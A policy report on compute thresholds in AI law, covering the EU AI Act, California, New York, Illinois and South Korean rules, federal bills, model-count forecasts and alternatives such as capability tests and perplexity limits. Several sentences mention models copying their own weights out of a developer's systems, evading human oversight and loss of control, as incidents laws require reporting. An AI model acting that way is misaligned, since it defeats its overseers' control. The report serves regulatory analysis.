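Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much extra pre-training compute would match the gain from reasoning models. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. Based on that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the gain was usually equivalent to around a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but it ranged from none to a hundredfold.

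The researchers think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were based on. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore match one trained with 2 × 10^25 on some mathematics and science tests while remaining well below the EU threshold. In Anthropic's Claude models, about half of the gain came from extra training and half from longer answers. But about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing barely improved.

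Reasoning training also made it possible for a company's newer model to outperform its older one with less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected total training compute to start growing again, because the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every four months and would soon stop being a small share of the total.

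That growth affects what a law should count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added only about 1% to the total. It is no longer safe to assume that later training adds so little. The EU counts cumulative training compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, so the growth of reinforcement learning will count toward its threshold. The EU measure still leaves out the compute used to generate answers for users.

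Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute on each answer would perform like a model trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP.

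In practice the gain is often smaller. Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't help, though developers have been raising those limits quickly. The user also has to pay for the extra compute on every question, which makes large-scale use difficult. Someone with a few important tasks might still find it worthwhile, and the cost is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year.

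Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models made a one-off jump in ability and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers increased both reinforcement learning and the inference compute used for longer answers over the same few months, so the trend alone does not show how much each contributed.

One response would be to count inference compute toward the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes this as prudent, because developers can trade training compute for inference compute. Ord objects that the same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on how people used it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that several organisations might run the same AI agent without knowing about one another, so none of them could report the total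 compute.

It seems more workable to keep training compute as the trigger and give models plenty of time to answer during evaluations. Heim and Koessler already recommend that evaluators use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out a model's full abilities. This approach would help regulators understand what models above the threshold can do, but it would not identify capable models below it.

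### Small and specialised models

Some dangerous models need very little compute. Researchers had MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, also took far less compute to train than a frontier language model.

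A lower threshold for particular fields can cover some of these models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In some fields a dangerous model may need so little compute that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* doubts any threshold would be practical. The EU's systemic-risk threshold does not cover models built for a single field, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

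General-purpose models can also cause harm well below 10^25 FLOP. Hooker mentions toxic text and models leaking private information from their training data. Both problems tend to get worse as models grow, but they also occur in much smaller ones. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is the wrong trigger for these problems. They would address privacy and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models, and discrimination in areas such as hiring through rules on how organisations use AI.

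## What crossing a compute threshold requires under each law

Laws in the EU, California and South Korea now attach duties to a compute threshold, and New York's will do so from 1 January 2027. Developers must assess risks, publish or file documents and report incidents, but none of the laws requires them to get permission before training or releasing a model. The laws differ most in how early these duties begin and in whether they cover models the developer never releases.

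| Law | Threshold | What counts towards it | Other conditions | Main duties | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Compute that directly updates the model's parameters | The model generates language, or images or video from text, and can do a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Release in the EU |
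| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Cumulative training compute | None | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Notification when the developer can foresee the crossing, the rest when the model crosses |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Start of training for the developer's status, release for the transparency report, every three months for internal use |
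| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much as in California, plus a filing with the state | From 1 January 2027, at similar points to California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Advanced technology and a risk of wide, serious harm | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, results to the ministry | Throughout the system's lifecycle, with no stated starting point |

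### The EU's two thresholds

The two EU figures have different legal weight. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold, so a provider whose model exceeds it has to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The 10^23 figure appears only in the European Commission's guidelines, which a court could disregard. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 is the version to use for checking the Act's wording.

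Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the AI Office can request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to use it properly. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting the model on the market.

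Providers of open-source models can skip the documentation, the information for other companies and the representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Under the Commission's interpretation, a licence that allows only research does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies with many users to negotiate separate terms. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open-source developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on these duties along with the stricter ones.

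Article 55 sets out the stricter duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. The provider must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. The AI Office considers a serious security breach reportable, including one in which a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's systems.

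These duties can also apply to models below the threshold. On its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the Commission may designate a model whose abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users. Designation could extend the duties to capable models that need little training compute, but only after someone has identified them.

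The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put a model on the EU market. A developer outside the EU can avoid the Act's duties by clearly ruling out distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition includes a developer that "intends to use" that much compute, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the state code. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

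All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

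Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, how they protect unreleased weights and how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release or to use extensively inside the company. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

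Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and substantial amendments to it on 27 March 2026. She had agreed the amendments with the legislature before signing the act, because she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 defined large developers by their spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million. The final law uses revenue instead, as California's does.

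The law firm Cooley notes that New York's law closely follows California's, with a few important differences (*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and repeated violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million each. The Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, so the duties may become more detailed without new legislation. As in California, the most demanding duties fall on large frontier developers, which Davis Polk describes as the upper of two tiers.

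New York's RAISE Act does not apply until January 2027, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to work out before then which tier they belong to. The law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a California developer cannot avoid it just by training its models outside New York.

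Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty to file disclosures with the state and the protections for whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, since any leading developer will operate in all three states.

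### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold, which a government decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's lifecycle, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

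The Korean law's duties apply to a system above that threshold only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of wide and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all the conditions. The Korean law is therefore narrower than the American ones, under which compute alone makes a company a frontier developer.

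The penalties are also small. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Large foreign companies must appoint a local agent, who submits the safety results for them.

### When the duties begin

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. It passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold on day 5 and the American and Korean ones on day 50.

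In the EU, the company should estimate its compute before the run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. If it learns this from an estimate finished a month before training starts, the notice is due at least two weeks before the first day. From day 5, the model has systemic risk and the Article 55 duties apply. The company should already have been assessing risks by then, because the Commission expects risk assessment throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins on day 1. The documentation and the summary of training data are not due until release.

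After the Hugging Face breach, one official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, so it might not enforce these duties on day 5. The early notification may therefore give the AI Office information well before the office is willing to use its powers.

In California the company becomes a frontier developer on day 1, because it has started training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It is less clear when the model becomes a frontier model, since SB 53 defines one as a model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which may exclude a half-trained model. A company that already has a frontier model must have a framework in place anyway, so the uncertainty matters mostly for a developer approaching the threshold for the first time.

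Duties under New York's RAISE Act may start even later. Wiley summarises the Act's definition of a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model. On that wording, a developer would have no duties under the Act while training its first frontier model.

South Korea's law refers to the whole AI lifecycle without saying when it starts. It also applies to businesses that develop AI and provide it to others or use AI in their products and services, so a company could argue that it has no duties until it offers something to customers. None of the American or Korean laws requires a company to announce a training run. A California official could first learn about a model from its transparency report, on the day the model is released.

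### Whether the EU Act covers a model used only inside the company

A company may train a model above 10^25 FLOP and then deploy it only internally. The AI Act never uses the term "internal deployment", but *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways the Act might cover such a model under Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act applies to. The paper then tests them against the exemptions later in the same article.

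The case for coverage draws on several parts of the Act and the guidelines:

- The Commission's wide reading of "placing on the market" includes internal processes that are essential to a product for others. A company might, for example, use a large unreleased model to generate the training data for a smaller public one.
- If a provider builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service, recital 97 says that the model counts as placed on the market. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. An internal coding assistant used by engineers in Dublin could therefore bring the underlying model under the Act.
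- The same recital exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The duty to notify the Commission before training ends would make little sense if nobody could be a provider until release.

When the Commission's powers took effect in August, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they also extend to unreleased models. This supports the idea that some duties start before release, but it does not settle whether a company has duties for a model it never intends to release.

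The case against covering models that a company uses only internally starts with the text of the articles. A company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, which means supplying it, and supply normally involves another party. The Commission's general guide to EU product law, which its AI guidelines follow, says that a product made for the manufacturer's own use is generally not placed on the market.

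Article 2(1) also treats systems and models differently. It applies to companies that put AI systems into service, including for their own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Lawmakers could have used the same wording for models if they had wanted to cover a company's own use of them. The passages suggesting that such use is covered are mostly in recitals, which help interpret the articles but cannot create duties that the articles leave out.

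The research exemptions also support this argument. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company whose model only helps to design the next model could rely on this exemption, the Article 2(8) exemption for testing before release, and the similar exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model.

Pistillo argues that these provisions can complement each other, so the exemptions need not cancel the wider scope. This seems sensible, because companies use unreleased models in different ways. An experimental model that a few researchers test and discard is almost certainly outside the Act. But if a company's public chatbot depends on an unreleased model to screen its answers, the Commission has a good argument that the Act covers that model.

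A model that writes code for the company's researchers is the hardest case. The exemption in Article 2(6) applies only if the model's sole purpose is scientific research and development, so it becomes less convincing once finance and sales staff also use the model. If only researchers use it, the company can say that all of the model's work is development. The company can also keep the model out of its European offices, which would weaken the argument that it is putting the model to its own use in the EU.

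That hard case is also the one that worries safety researchers most. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of an internal model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) connects this case to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, and concludes that companies cannot assume the Act does not apply to models they keep in-house.

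California's law directly addresses internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. This duty covers only assessments the developer has carried out, so a developer that does few of them will have little to report.

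### The 2023 executive order

For a short time, the US federal government required reports at an earlier stage than the EU does. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any current or planned training above its compute thresholds. Companies also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected them and how the model performed when testers attacked it.

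In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have had to say whether it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule also covered owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

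The order's reporting requirement covered internal models as well as released ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never issued a final rule. The state laws use the same 10^26 figure and the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations".

### The federal bills of 2026

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also uses a threshold of 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Rep. Obernolte's office said the bill grew out of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. The sponsors had released that framework as a discussion draft in June (US House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

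The compute count in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". The last phrase is awkward because the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, and these changes may use no training compute.

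Compute determines who counts as a frontier developer, with further duties depending on revenue and AI spending. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also need a public safety framework and an annual independent audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety work continuously.

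The spending test would cover some companies that California's revenue test misses, such as a start-up that spends billions on training but has only $100 million in annual revenue. A company that does not release its models and has no revenue would still fall outside the upper tiers of both laws, however much it spent, though both would require it to report critical incidents.

The bill is clearer than the EU Act about unreleased models. It covers models that a company makes available or uses in commerce, and a large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with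 the option of renewal.

Under the bill, reportable incidents would include loss of control of a frontier model and theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. If OpenAI's models had used enough training compute, the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

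A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It is unclear whether the draft contains a compute threshold. An earlier federal bill, from 2025, covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Trump administration has its own framework for frontier models but had not published it by mid-October. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders do not know which models it covers.

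Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, apparently sets its threshold at a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said the bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. The EU uses the same figure.

The draft has a lower threshold, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to revise at least the wording on state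 laws.

Sacks had the opposite complaint, that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. The forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 gives some support to his claim about coverage. The harm to start-ups would depend on what duties the draft attaches to the threshold and whether it exempts smaller companies.

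## How models outgrow a fixed threshold and how it can be revised

At the end of 2023, when EU lawmakers agreed on 10^25 FLOP as the sign of an unusually powerful model, only four known models exceeded it. By mid-2025, more than 30 did. As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including some that are no longer near the frontier. It can also cover too few models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained some of its leading models with less compute than outsiders had assumed.

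### The forecast to 2028

The forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published in April 2025. They first estimated how fast global AI compute use would grow. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A separate forecast, based on chip production, chip efficiency and spending on data centres, gave 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of 4.1-fold a year.

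The forecast assumes that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments, answering users and other uses. The forecast then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, assuming that the pattern in the 2023 data continues. In that data, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest model accounted for about 90% of the total, and models that used between a hundredth and a tenth as much accounted for about 9%.

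The result depends heavily on how much of a year's training compute goes into the largest model. Suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP in total and the largest model takes 10% of it, or 10^26. That leaves about 9 × 10^26 FLOP for models in the top band, between 10^25 and 10^26, which is enough for 30 models that average 3 × 10^25. If the largest model takes half the total, the top band starts at 5 × 10^25 and has room for perhaps six models. The share has varied widely in the past, so Kumar and Manning let it range from 5% to 50% and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

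The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals, so they include old models that developers may have withdrawn. The number of new models each year is a better guide to a regulator's workload. Going by the medians, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began.

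The EU's caseload could be smaller than the forecast, because some models never reach the EU market and some video models may not count as general-purpose. It could also be larger, because the database omits less notable models and the forecast excludes companies that modify someone else's model.

Kumar and Manning tested their method by using it to reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual figure fell inside the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years.

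### What the counts show so far

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, identifies 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. The forecast's median for the end of 2025 was 45, so the count was roughly on track to match it. Only two models on the list are estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26.

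Many of these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, were too high by that factor, the model's actual compute would be below the EU threshold.

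Inferring compute from scores also overestimates the compute of any developer that trains unusually efficiently, as Anthropic says it does. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

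The disclosure shows that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP can be a poor guide to the number of very capable ones. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP may still be right, since one company's models are a small part of the total. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone might miss capable models and had already left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. He also said that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use, so his claim about OpenAI's models needs support from another source.

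### How the Commission can change the EU figure

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which amends or adds to the non-essential parts of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to use this power when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators.

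The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. It then sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either body can block the act but not rewrite it. They have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The act takes effect before the period ends only if both say they will not object.

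In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can use those criteria to designate models below the threshold, so leaving them unchanged makes the level of the threshold more important.

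*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold reflected the technology of late 2023, and observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. Those concerns point towards a higher threshold. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

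There is no sign that the Commission had adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026, so the figure apparently remains 10^25. Even an act adopted that month would probably not take effect before March 2027.

California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can amend those definitions.

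### Raising the number

Raising the fixed threshold is the simplest change. Developers would still know the number before they started training, and the AI Office could concentrate on fewer models. By the forecast's median estimates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover 24 models at the end of 2026 instead of 77.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring relief for about two years. The forecast puts 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, slightly more than it puts above 10^25 at the end of 2026. The Commission would then need to raise the threshold again.

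A more serious problem is that, if Anthropic's disclosure is accurate, a tenfold increase would free most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate them one by one, but it would have to identify them first, and it would no longer be notified automatically during training. A smaller increase, for example to 3 × 10^25, would remove many older models with less of this risk, but the new threshold would need replacing sooner.

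### Measuring against the largest model

A law could set its threshold as a fraction of the compute used to train the largest model so far, instead of as a fixed number. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. Until the next update, the rules apply to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute.

A threshold set relative to the largest model could give regulators a steadier workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 35, so the actual number is uncertain, but the median does not keep rising as it does with a fixed threshold.

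A relative threshold has the drawback that one company's decision changes the rules for everyone else. Before February 2025, the largest model with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's compute would have been 5 × 10^24. The release of Grok-3 would have raised it about ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o would then have fallen below the threshold, although nothing about its abilities or dangers had changed.

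A relative threshold makes sense if the main worry is new abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest models. It makes less sense if models become dangerous at some absolute level of ability, because the threshold keeps rising after models reach that level. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest model, which companies usually keep secret. And because the threshold still measures compute, a developer with unusually efficient methods could build a leading model and stay below it.

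### Testing what a model can do

A capability test avoids using compute as a proxy. The law would apply to any model that reached a given score, for example on a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This would cover small distilled models and models that improve by spending longer on each answer.

However, a test no longer separates the most capable models from the rest once every leading model scores close to the maximum. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal trigger based on MMLU would have needed a replacement within a few years.

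A related problem is proving that a model is safe. Developers often justify a release by showing that the model cannot do something dangerous, which requires tests hard enough for it to fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few such tests remain and suggests measuring models on previously unsolved problems instead. That may help researchers, but it would make an awkward legal trigger because nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is.

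Timing is the main reason not to replace compute thresholds with capability tests. The tests give reliable results only when a model is largely trained, so a trigger based on them could not make developers notify regulators before training, as the EU rules can. Capability tests work better for deciding which safeguards a model needs or for adding models that a compute threshold has missed.

### Regulating the company

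*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. The rules might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount. The paper compares this with financial services and insurance, where US law often regulates the firm because its products change quickly. It estimates that five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

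They argue that training compute will become a worse proxy for ability and that updating the threshold will not fix this. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. They also describe a case that no threshold handles well. Suppose a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then uses that design to train a new model with much less compute. The new model may be more capable than the old one but still fall below the threshold.

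A company-based rule covers both models, however the company trained them. It also covers risks that are not specific to any one model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging safety systems. A model that the company uses only internally is easier to regulate too, because the company has duties whether or not it releases anything.

A spending threshold could miss a small developer that distils a dangerous ability from a larger model or fine-tunes an open-weight one. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only ones, and they accept that some requirements may concern a model's properties. A large company could also try to avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into separate firms, so the law would have to add affiliates' spending together, as California's does for revenue.

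A regulator that knows which companies matter still needs to know when one of them is about to train a new model. This would require a separate duty to report planned models, with its own trigger so that companies do not have to report every experiment. A compute threshold could be that trigger even if it no longer determined which companies were regulated.

The EU would probably need new legislation to attach duties to companies instead of models, because the AI Act attaches them to models and a delegated act can change only non-essential elements. American lawmakers are closer to the Carnegie approach. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would add a spending test.

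### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended that developers compare models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If the loss is L, measured with natural logarithms, then:

Perplexity = e^L

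A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's internal figures and acknowledged that they would help competitors.

Under the proposal, each developer would voluntarily adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would not trigger legal duties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field would agree to such limits.

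Perplexity captures progress that a compute threshold misses, because a developer that finds a better algorithm or better data can train models to a lower perplexity with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers can also use scaling laws to predict the loss before a run starts, but they cannot reliably predict a specific dangerous ability this way.

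Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

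OpenAI's data support the objection about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz observes that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Pre-training began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so the same limit would have had much more effect in 2026.

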